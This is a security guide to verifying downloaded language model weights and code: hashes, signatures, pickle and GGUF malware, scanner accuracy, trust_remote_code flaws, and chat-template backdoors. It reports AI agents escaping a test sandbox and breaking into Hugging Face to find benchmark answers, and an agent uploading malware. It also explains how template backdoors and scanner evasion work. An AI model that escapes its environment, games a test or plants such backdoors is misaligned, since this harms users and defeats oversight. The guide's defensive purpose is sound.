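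A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number. SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which programs usually show as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but any change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding them is impractical. To make a malicious file that matches the hash of an existing one, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files. Someone who can choose both files, one harmless and one malicious, has an easier task:

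2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts

Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by brute force would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second, and no publicly known method is fast enough to make it practical. The revision IDs use an older function, SHA-1, for which researchers have produced two files with the same hash. Comparing SHA-256 hashes is therefore worthwhile even with a pinned revision.

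If the hashes match, the file was not damaged during the download or changed after the hash was computed. A match doesn't show whether the file was safe when the hash was computed.

The hub shows SHA-256 hashes for large files such as R1's 163 shards. A user can collect these hashes without copying them one by one from the website by cloning the repository with Git and skipping the large files. Git saves a small text file containing the expected hash in place of each shard. For the Python code and other small files, the user has to compute and record the SHA-256 hashes. The user can check against these hashes to detect later changes, and anyone who has reviewed the code can publish their own hashes for comparison.

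Computing the hashes for R1 takes about 11 minutes if the computer can process 1 GB a second. A mismatch usually comes from an interrupted download or a different revision. If the mismatch persists after a second download, it is safest not to load the file.

### Attacks on the hub itself

A hash on the download page is weak protection against someone who controls the hub, because they could replace both the file and its hash. Two cases show how an attacker might get that kind of access.

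*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in early 2024 researchers found a flaw in one of Hugging Face's own security features, a service that converted pickle files to safetensors. The service had to load each pickle file to read it, which could run any code the file contained. HiddenLayer showed that a malicious file could steal the access token of the service's bot. An attacker could then have proposed altered weights to other repositories in the bot's name. The owners would still have had to accept the changes, but they had good reason to trust a bot that Hugging Face ran. DeepSeek released R1 as safetensors, so its weights didn't need this service. Anyone who converts someone else's pickle file also risks running malicious code, and should do it on an isolated machine.

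The second case was an actual break-in. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had entered its production servers. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and was testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

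The agents got in through the system that processes datasets. One specially made dataset caused a server to return its local files, including passwords and access tokens, and another ran commands. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also found access tokens for 14 users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform.

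No model files are known to have changed in the intrusion at Hugging Face. The company first reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said its published software packages were clean. Its later reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed and says no other public models, datasets or packages were affected. All five datasets seem to be related to the benchmark.

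Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised release doesn't prove the intruder lacked write access. The agents had enough access to change one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and propose merging the change, though OpenAI reports that the change never reached a release. The agents were after test answers, so they had little reason to alter R1, but an intruder who wanted to might have had the opportunity.

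Anyone who saved R1's hashes before 9 July 2026 can check this without relying on either company. If the hashes of a fresh download match the saved hashes, the break-in didn't change those files. This check only works if the saved hashes were stored elsewhere.

### Signed models

A digital signature lets a user detect a change even if the attacker controls the download site. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The main standard for models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

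The publisher's program computes a hash for every file in the release, including the settings and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The user downloads the model and the signature and runs a program such as `model_signing`. This program uses the publisher's public key to check that the manifest is authentic, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If anyone has altered a file, the check fails. An attacker could change the manifest to match the altered files, but could not sign it without the private key.

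The user also needs to know whose signature to expect. The standard allows signing through Sigstore, a free service that replaces the publisher's long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to a login. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* lists Google and GitHub among the accepted logins. Anyone with such an account can produce a valid signature, so the user has to tell the program which identity to accept and should get that identity from the developer's website.

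Adoption has been slow. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, which made it the first major hub to do so. NVIDIA's instructions have the user download the certificate from its site along with the model. It's safer to save the certificate once and reuse it, because an attacker who took over the site could replace both. The signature on NVIDIA's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published the copy, not that Meta did.

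OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically when people upload them. Each signature uses the uploader's Kaggle identity and is recorded in a public log. This would expose an impostor who uses a different account, but someone who stole the uploader's login could probably sign too. DeepSeek released R1 without an OMS signature, as did OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, so users of those models have to rely on hashes.

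A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It recommends that developers sign the model as soon as training ends and again when they publish it.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components used to make a model, such as the base model, datasets and software. For a quantized copy of R1, it could name the official revision, the version of the conversion program and the calibration data. If someone later discovered a fault in that version of the conversion program, an organisation with dozens of models could quickly find the affected ones.

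Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry but don't prove it cryptographically. Signing the list shows who wrote it, but the author may still be wrong or lying. CoSAI therefore treats each entry as a claim by a named party, whom users can stop trusting if the claim proves false. For R1, even an honest list by an outsider would have a large gap where the training data should be.

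### Using a community copy or converting the weights

For a community GGUF file of R1, such as Unsloth's, a matching hash shows that the user has the file Unsloth published, but it doesn't prove that Unsloth converted DeepSeek's weights faithfully. Users who would rather not rely on a third party's conversion can download the official weights, check their hashes and convert them with llama.cpp.

For a Q4_K_M copy of R1, this involves three sets of files:

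| Files | Size |
|---|---|
| Official 8-bit weights | 671 GB |
| Intermediate 16-bit GGUF | 1,342 GB |
| Finished Q4_K_M GGUF | 404 GB |

Older versions of llama.cpp can't read DeepSeek's 8-bit format, so the user first has to expand the weights to 16 bits, which takes another 1,342 GB. All the files together take up 2,417 GB. Deleting the official weights before the last step lowers the peak to 2,013 GB, slightly more than a 2 TB drive holds.

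The download is often the slowest part. At 100 megabits a second, the official weights take about 15 hours, compared with 9 for a finished Q4_K_M copy. The conversion then reads and writes about 3,760 GB in total, which takes just over an hour on a drive that averages 1 GB a second. The calculations take additional time, so it is sensible to allow several hours for the conversion.

The computer doing the conversion doesn't need to be able to run R1, because the program works on one block of weights at a time. The largest block combines one matrix from each of a layer's 256 experts. Its 3.8 billion numbers take up about 15 GB at 32 bits each, so a PC with 64 GB of memory should be enough.

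Converting R1 is worth the trouble for an organisation that will use it with confidential data or give it tools, especially since one conversion can serve every machine. Converting also avoids any changes a third party made to the chat template. For one person who mainly wants to chat with the model on an isolated computer, a pinned copy from an established converter is a reasonable choice.

Quantizing the model yourself is harder below 4 bits, because a good copy needs an importance matrix, and computing one for R1 means running the model at high precision. Some converters publish their matrix as a separate file. Using that file with the official weights is a good compromise, because the converter can then influence how the weights are rounded but not the original weights.

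There is much less reason to rely on someone else's converted copy of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's weights are already in a 4-bit format that llama.cpp supports, so the conversion mostly repackages them, and the original and converted files together need about 130 GB of disk space.

A model file that the user makes has no published hash to compare it with. The user should record the file's hash, along with the official revision, llama.cpp version and settings used to make it. CoSAI recommends that anyone who quantizes a model sign the result, which lets an organisation's other machines check the file before loading it.

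## Checking the weight files for hidden programs

A matching hash shows that a weight file is the one its publisher released, but the publisher may have hidden a program in it. Whether loading the file can run that program depends mainly on the format. Pickle files can run a program when loaded, unlike safetensors files, and GGUF files need further checking. The official weights of R1 and gpt-oss-120b are safetensors, so this check takes their users only a few minutes. It takes longer for older models and for versions that other people have modified.

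### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order, keeping intermediate results in a pile called the stack. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives the example of a pickle that stores one sentence. Without the bookkeeping, it has two instructions:

1. Put the text "data I want to share with a friend" on the stack.
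2. Stop and return what is on the stack.

More complicated objects need functions. To rebuild a matrix of weights, for example, Python may have to call a function that reads the numbers from elsewhere in the file and arranges them in rows and columns. Pickle therefore has instructions for fetching a function by name and calling it, and the format doesn't limit which function that is. A pickle could just as well contain these instructions:

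1. Fetch Python's `print` function.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack.
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Stop.

Loading this file prints "hello" on the screen. If the file instead named a function that runs system commands, loading it could install malware or send the user's passwords to an attacker.

A pickle can only name functions that are already on the user's computer, not define new ones. This gives little protection, because Python has built-in functions that run any text as code, and the pickle can supply the text. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) lists six instructions, out of pickle's 68, that can lead to code running.

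PyTorch, the most common library for training models, saves its files with pickle by default, usually under names ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found pickle files in 44.9% of the hub's popular repositories in March 2025. Large language models, including Qwen3 and Llama 4, have mostly moved to safetensors. But other people who train these models further sometimes publish the result with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. The model runs without that file, so it is best not to download it.

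### Safetensors and its audit

*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the three parts of a safetensors file. The file starts with a number that gives the length of the header. The header is text that lists each block of weights, with its name, number format, shape, and start and end positions. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

One of R1's expert matrices has 2,048 by 7,168 numbers of one byte each, so its positions in the file must satisfy:

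end − start = 2,048 × 7,168 × 1 = 14,680,064 bytes

The loader checks this sum for every block and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker can't put such an instruction in the file.

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* adds that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

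The most notable problem was that a file could contain extra data after the last block of weights. Such a file could be valid both as a safetensors model and as a ZIP archive or a model in another format, so two programs could load different models from it. As a demonstration, the auditors made their PDF report double as a ZIP archive. The library now refuses files with extra data at the end.

Headers that listed the same name twice caused a similar problem. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, but other programs might accept them and differ in which entry they used. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation, which helps only if the developers of those programs follow it.

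The auditors also warned that a script for converting pickle files to safetensors could run malicious code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the script. HiddenLayer later demonstrated the same weakness in the hub's conversion service.

Hugging Face fixed nine of the ten problems and left a minor one in place for compatibility with other libraries. Two consultants spent only a week auditing one version of the library, but the format is simple enough to check much of it in that time. The audit doesn't cover other programs that read safetensors files. These could have memory errors that a malformed file could exploit, as a later section discusses.

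### What a GGUF file can hide

GGUF files contain no pickle instructions either. They start with a header, settings and a list of the blocks of weights, followed by the weights themselves. However, the settings include the chat template, which the engine runs on every conversation. Engines such as llama.cpp also ignore any data after the last block, whereas the safetensors library rejects files with such data.

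An attacker recently used both features together. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models. Two of them had a Windows trojan, stored after the last block of weights, that would give an outsider remote control of the computer. Loading the model did not start the trojan, but the attacker later changed the chat templates so that the model's replies included a request to run a command that would unpack and start it.

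The five models had 2,428 downloads. The word "victims" in the title is an overstatement, because one person can download a file several times and downloading it doesn't by itself infect a computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled all five, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have.

It is easy to check a GGUF file for extra data, because its header shows where the weights should end:

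expected file size = start of the weight section + end position of the last block

If the file is noticeably longer than this, it contains data that the engine doesn't use. Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar makes the comparison without running anything, and can write a clean copy with the same weights. An ordinary antivirus scan is not enough, since it can miss a compressed program. Someone could also hide a program inside the weights, as researchers showed in 2021 with a method called EvilModel. The size check would miss that program, but something else would again be needed to start it.

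### How pickle scanners work

A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them. Most scanners, including picklescan and ModelScan, check the instructions against a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands.

Other tools use a list of allowed functions and reject everything else. PyTorch's weights-only loading does this as it loads the file, allowing only a small set of functions for rebuilding weights. Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, has a similar list for machine learning files, which the company built from 3,000 pickle files in the hub's top repositories (*Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*). The list includes only functions that cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other functions or load another pickle. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of each machine learning library to work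 out which functions its models need, and makes a separate list for each library.

SafePickle is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell malicious files from clean ones. It calculates the proportion of each type of instruction in a file and ignores which functions the file names. It can therefore recognise a malicious file that uses an unfamiliar function, but it can't show which instruction is dangerous.

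The table compares the tools on about 84 malicious and 252 clean files that Kellas and colleagues collected. Ohayon and colleagues used a slightly different count of the same collection. For the two loaders, PyTorch weights-only and PickleBall, "flagged" means that the loader refused to load the file.

| Tool | Method | Tested by | Malicious files caught | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
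| picklescan | Forbidden list | Ohayon and colleagues | 97% | 7% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | Kellas and colleagues | 89% | 6% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | Ohayon and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| fickling | Rule-based warnings | Ohayon and colleagues | 88% | 43% |
| SafePickle | Classifier | Ohayon and colleagues | 93% | 39% |
| ClamAV | General antivirus | Ohayon and colleagues | 27% | 1% |
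| PyTorch weights-only | Allowed list | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 38% |
| PickleBall | Allowed list for each library | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 20% |

The two results for ModelScan can't both describe how it works in normal use. Ohayon and colleagues counted any reported issue, however minor, as an alarm, which may be why every clean file failed. Kellas and colleagues' figure of 6% is more believable.

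Fickling's results also depend on who tested it. In Trail of Bits' own test, the allowed list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones, but Trail of Bits made those malicious files itself by inserting code into clean ones. Ohayon and colleagues seem to have used fickling's general warnings instead of the allowed list, so their result is weak evidence about the list.

SafePickle did better on its developers' own data, where it caught 87.5% of malicious files and flagged only 3% of clean ones. The 39% in the table comes from applying the same trained classifier to files from elsewhere, which is closer to how a user would apply it. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81 for this test, a measure that combines missed files and false alarms. Their published rates imply about 76 malicious files caught, 6 missed and 100 false alarms, which gives a much lower score:

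F1 = 2 × 76 ÷ (2 × 76 + 100 + 6) ≈ 59%

Picklescan scored 87 on the same files, so SafePickle is not a good replacement for it. SafePickle may be useful alongside picklescan, since it caught all nine files in a set that researchers had designed to evade scanners. It also caught all five files in a set of real malicious files, while picklescan and ModelScan each caught four and fickling caught one.

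False alarms matter a lot because malicious files are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pickle files are malicious. At the rates in the table, picklescan would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 744 clean files. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the file, but it usually doesn't prove that someone has tampered with it.

The weights-only loader's 38% overstates the problem for someone running a language model, because all 95 clean files it refused came from four libraries for labelling text, processing speech and recognising objects in images. It loaded every clean model from the other 12 libraries, including all 76 from Sentence Transformers, a popular library for text models. A file of language model weights that the loader refuses is therefore unusual and deserves suspicion.

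### Why forbidden lists fail

A forbidden list works only if it includes every dangerous function. Any of Python's many libraries may contain a function that runs code indirectly, and new libraries appear all the time. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on the hub, and the scanners missed it. In Kellas and colleagues' test, five of the nine files that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list.

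The scanner also has to read a file exactly as PyTorch does. If it can't parse a file that PyTorch can load, it may miss any program hidden inside.

Picklescan had both kinds of weakness. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), by the security company JFrog, describes three flaws that JFrog reported to picklescan's maintainers on 29 June 2025 and published on 2 December. Each had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Two made picklescan stop with an error on malicious files that PyTorch would still load. The third, in how picklescan matched names against its list, made it label a dangerous function as merely suspicious. Version 0.0.31 fixed all three on 2 September 2025. Ohayon and colleagues measured the 97% detection rate on version 0.0.30, which still had these flaws, so a scanner can do well on known malicious files and still have serious gaps.

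JFrog nevertheless prefers forbidden lists, as long as a research team keeps them up to date. It argues that strict allowed lists slow developers down and tempt them to turn the protection off. The text library flair gives this some support, since it disables PyTorch's weights-only loading because its own models would not load otherwise. JFrog also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells a scanner that depends on its research team. For large language models, an allowed list is the better choice because it rarely blocks legitimate models.

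### Malicious models on the hub

Attackers do use pickle files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites an earlier scan in which a tool called MalHug found 91 malicious models.

ReversingLabs, a security company, found two more, reported them to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025 and made the case public in February. Loading either model's pickle opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the victim's computer. The hub's scanner, picklescan, had not marked the files as unsafe because both were damaged partway through, which made it stop with an error. Python would have run the malicious instructions before it reached the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed picklescan to handle such files.

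The two models probably did little harm. They were compressed in an unusual format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a real attack.

Rapid7, another security company, describes more dangerous files in *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026. It found several .pth files that a suspicious account had uploaded to the hub. When PyTorch loaded them, they downloaded and started a remote-access trojan for Linux, which contacted its operator through a service that hid the operator's server. Rapid7 doesn't report any victims. The hub already showed a warning for these files. Their size was another clue, since the three whose sizes Rapid7 gives were between 495 and 1,583 bytes, far too small to contain a language model.

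According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent produced and uploaded a fake Llama model on 24 November 2026, with password-stealing code in two pickle files and in the repository's Python files. The code first ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's passwords. PyTorch 2.6 and later would have blocked the pickles by default. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights, only malicious Python code, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A clean pickle scan doesn't show that the rest of a repository is safe. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog, which discovered them, found no outside victims.

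### Reading Hugging Face's warnings

The hub scans every file each time someone changes a repository. It runs ClamAV and picklescan, and shows results from Protect AI, JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), which combines many antivirus programs. Hugging Face's older documentation says ClamAV can't detect malicious pickles. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added this ability, but the 27% detection rate in the table suggests ClamAV still misses most of them.

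Each file can have a badge showing the scan result. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting to start, is still running, or has failed, so it does not show that the file is clean. If no badge appears after a few minutes, the user should assume that the scan failed. This matters because two of the picklescan flaws, and the damaged files that ReversingLabs found, made the scanner fail in this way.

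For pickle files, the hub also lists the functions and other Python objects that the file imports, and highlights suspicious ones. A normal file of language model weights needs very few, mostly PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding blocks of numbers. In Kellas and colleagues' collection, the 12 libraries that worked with weights-only loading each used three to five. A weight file has no legitimate need for a function that runs commands, evaluates text as code or opens a network connection.

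Warnings are common and mostly harmless. *DITTO* (2026) examined recent pickle files in popular repositories and found Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of its "unsafe" labels are false alarms. Even so, someone who can't explain a warning is safer choosing another file, since most language models are available without pickle. A "safe" label is not a guarantee either, as Hugging Face describes its pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof".

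### What to do with each type of file

| File | Can loading it run code? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| .safetensors | Not by design | Load it with an up-to-date engine |
| .gguf | Not from the weights, but the engine runs the chat template | Check for extra data at the end and read the template |
| .bin, .pt, .pth, .pkl | Yes, if it contains pickle | Use a safetensors version, or follow the steps below |
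| .h5 and other older formats | Sometimes | Avoid them for language models |
| .py | Yes, when the user allows remote code | Read it first, as the next section explains |

If a repository has both safetensors and pickle files, the user should download only the safetensors files. In the Transformers library, setting `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if there are no safetensors files, so the library can't load a pickle file instead.

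If a model is available only as a pickle file, PyTorch's weights-only loading is the best protection. PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13 and made it the default in 2.6. Version 2.6 also fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that PyTorch's developers disclosed in April 2025. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, the flaw let a malicious file run code even with weights-only loading turned on. Kellas and colleagues' perfect result for this loader comes from malicious files that didn't target such flaws, so isolating the machine is still sensible.

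A careful user would proceed as follows:

1. Check the hub's scan results and list of functions, and reject the file if a scan failed or a function has no clear purpose.
2. Move the file to an isolated machine or virtual machine with no network access, passwords or valuable data.
3. Load it there with the latest PyTorch and set `weights_only=True` explicitly, because some libraries turn the default off.
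4. If PyTorch refuses the file, stop. Many error messages and online guides suggest setting `weights_only=False`, which removes the protection exactly when the file is most suspicious.
5. If it loads, save the weights as safetensors, copy only that new file off the machine and record its hash.

If the file needs a function that the loader doesn't allow, the user can ask the publisher for a safetensors version. The user can also tell PyTorch to allow individual functions, but that is only safe for someone who has read each function's source code and understands what it does with any input. For most people, it makes more sense to use a different model.

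## Reading the code and chat template shipped with the model

Some models come with Python files that can do anything the user can do on the computer, whereas safetensors weights can't run a program. The chat template can do less to the computer, but it affects the model much more because it produces the text the model receives. The Python files and the template are both plain text, so a person can check them before loading anything.

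### What trust_remote_code does

When a program asks the Transformers library to load a model, the library works through these steps:

1. It downloads the configuration file, config.json, which names the model's architecture.
2. It checks whether it has its own code for that architecture, and whether an entry called `auto_map` points to Python files in the repository.
3. If it needs those files and the user hasn't set `trust_remote_code=True`, it asks for permission or stops with an error.
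4. With permission, it copies the files to a cache folder and imports them. Python immediately runs every statement that is outside a function or class.
5. It builds the network from the classes in the files, loads the weights, and runs the classes' code again for every token.

Nothing confines this code. It has the same access to files, saved passwords and the network as the person who started the program.

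Models with new architectures need permission to run their own code because a configuration file can only describe variations on designs that the library already supports. Transformers did not yet support R1's form of attention or its method of choosing experts, so DeepSeek included the Python files to let people run the model on the day it was released.

If the setting is on, Transformers uses the repository's files even when it has its own code for the model, so an old command copied from a model card can expose the user to an unnecessary risk. According to Hugging Face's *text-generation-inference documentation*, the same flag also lets the company's serving program convert pickle files, because Hugging Face treats it as a measure of the user's trust in the provider. The inference engine LMDeploy turned the setting on for every model, with no way to turn it off, according to Vulners' *lmdeploy*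 (2026). It is worth checking an engine's documentation before assuming that the setting is off.

### Flaws that get around the setting

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker run code through a single field in config.json, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. The field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, normally selects a version of the attention code. If an attacker put the name of their own repository there, the library would download and run that repository's Python.

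Pluto Security says the flaw affects only Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional kernels package installed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Hugging Face released 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, so anyone who installed Transformers in late 2025 and never updated may still be exposed. Searching config.json for the field takes a few seconds.

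A later flaw is milder. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 copy a Python file that customises text generation into the cache before asking for permission. If the user refuses, the library doesn't run the file but leaves it on the disk, where a later load that the user trusts might pick it up. There was no patch on 1 September 2026, so the centre advises users to inspect or clear the cache folder, `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`, from time to time.

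Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, had a similar fault before version 0.38.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* explains that it could check one repository for Python files and then run a file from another. The same safeguard has had several independent mistakes, which is a good reason to isolate the machine as well.

### Avoiding the developer's Python

The best option is to wait until the library or engine has built-in support for the model, although this delays using it. For example, Hugging Face later added DeepSeek-V3's architecture, which R1 shares, to Transformers. The built-in code comes from a project that many people read and use, and it doesn't change when somebody edits the model's repository.

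Another option is to use a GGUF file. An engine such as llama.cpp has its own code for each architecture and reads only the weights, settings and chat template from the file, so it needs no Python from the repository.

Someone who can't wait and needs the Python files should read them at one revision and pin that revision, as Hugging Face's security policy recommends. eltociear's *chore*, a proposal from the day DeepSeek released R1, shows why pinning matters. It would change one line of R1's configuration code, and the only explanation given is "minor fix". Nothing suggests bad intent, but if DeepSeek accepted such a proposal, anyone who allowed remote code and hadn't pinned a revision would run the new line the next time they loaded R1.

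The `auto_map` entry can point to Python files in a different repository, which pinning `revision` doesn't cover. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for pinning those files. It's simpler to download the files, read them and load the model from a local folder, after checking that `auto_map` doesn't point to another repository.

### Reading a modelling file

R1's main Python file, modeling_deepseek.py, has very roughly 1,800 lines. Most of it is repetitive, and a Python programmer could probably check it in an afternoon. Martin and colleagues found nothing overtly malicious in the official version in January 2025. Someone checking a copy from a source other than DeepSeek can compare it with the official file and read only the differences.

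The file defines the parts of the network in order, starting with small classes that rescale numbers and encode each token's position. It then defines the expert, the router that picks eight experts, the attention layer, a class that combines these into one layer, and a class that stacks the layers. The last classes turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Nearly every line multiplies, adds, reshapes or sorts blocks of numbers. None of this requires the internet, a command line or the user's documents.

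A sensible order for reading is:

1. Open the file in a text editor, without loading the model.
2. Read the imports, the lines that name the other software the file uses. Moonshot's version of DeepSeek's file for Kimi K2.5 shows what is normal: modules for mathematics, for blocks of numbers and for Transformers itself.
3. Search the whole file for further imports. DeepSeek's router class has a harmless one inside a function, and a harmful one could be there too.
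4. Search for the items in the table below.
5. Read every statement outside functions and classes, because Python runs these as soon as it imports the file. In DeepSeek's file they do things like checking whether a faster attention library is installed.
6. Find every place that uses `input_ids`, the numbers of the tokens in the text. A language model normally just looks them up in a table.
7. Do the same for the other Python files, and record the hash of each one.

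| What to search for | Examples | Harmless matches |
|---|---|---|
| Network calls | `requests`, `urllib`, `socket` | `torch.distributed`, which moves data between GPUs |
| Shell commands, or text run as code | `subprocess`, `os.system`, `exec`, `eval` | `model.eval()`, which switches a network out of training mode |
| Encoded strings | `base64`, long runs of random-looking characters | `tokenizer.decode`, which turns tokens into text |
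| Reads outside the model folder | `open`, `os.getenv`, paths to the home folder | A tokenizer opening its own vocabulary file |
| Files from somewhere else | `torch.load`, `from_pretrained` with another repository's name | The usage example in a comment |

Step 6 is included because a backdoor can work without any of the items in the table. A few lines of ordinary arithmetic could compare the token numbers with a fixed sequence and change the scores when they match. Some comparisons are legitimate. For example, the text-classification class in DeepSeek's file checks for the padding token, which fills up short texts.

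#### An altered copy

An altered copy of DeepSeek's modelling file that someone uploaded to the hub illustrates the procedure. It imports `os`, `re` and `requests`, none of which the network needs. The `requests` module sends data over the internet.

The reason is a new class near the end that adds advertising. It reads a web address and a key from the computer's settings, turns the model's input back into text, and sends up to 500 characters of it, with a country code, to an advertising service. It then adds the service's reply to the prompt, labelled as a sponsored advert. The class does this only if somebody has set both the address and the key and a program selects it instead of the normal class. The comments describe this openly, so it looks like a commercial experiment rather than an attack.

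Two details show why reading the comments isn't enough. The function that collects the text takes the first 500 characters of the whole input, which could include a confidential system prompt, although it is described as taking the user's last message. If the configuration doesn't name a tokenizer, the class fetches one from an account called "DeepSeekAI", but DeepSeek's real account is "deepseek-ai".

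The copy also changes the model's calculations. According to a comment in the attention class, it omits a method for scaling token positions "for brevity". DeepSeek uses that method to let the model handle long texts, so the altered version would probably give worse answers. A line-by-line comparison with the official file would reveal the omission, which a search for network calls would miss.

This procedure works well for code that steals data or contacts a server, but less well for deliberate bugs, such as a wrong index that lets a special input crash the program, because these look like honest mistakes.

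### How a chat template can hide instructions

Suppose an application sends a model two messages, the system prompt "Answer briefly" and the user's question "What is the capital of Australia?" For each message in order, a typical template writes a marker that shows who is speaking, then the text, then a marker that ends the message. It then writes the marker that opens the model's turn, so that the next token the model produces starts an answer.

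Most developers write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions, loops and functions for editing text. They need these features for tool calls and reasoning modes. An attacker can use the same features to add a rule like this:

if the user's latest message contains the trigger: model input = hidden instruction + normal input

otherwise: model input = normal input

The engine applies the template on every request, so the rule still applies after a restart and in every copy of the file. The model receives the hidden instruction as part of the system prompt, which developers train models to obey. The user sees only the question and the answer. A filter that checks the user's message misses the instruction because the template adds it afterwards.

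The attacker needs only a GGUF file to edit and an account to upload it, not training data or a GPU. The weights are unchanged, so every test of the weights alone gives the same result as on the original file.

### What the template study found

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) first described the attack for the security company Pillar Security. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) summarised the results in February.

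In the main test, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the clean or the altered template, and with or without the phrase. This separates the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase itself.

| Model | Correct, clean template and no trigger | Correct, altered template and trigger |
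|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

When used alone, the phrase and the altered template each changed accuracy by less than two points on average. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

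In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a link the attacker chose. Models included a visible link in 91% of triggered cases on average and a link hidden in a web page comment in 81%. The rate fell to about 68% when the link had to be encoded in base64. No model produced the link without the trigger.

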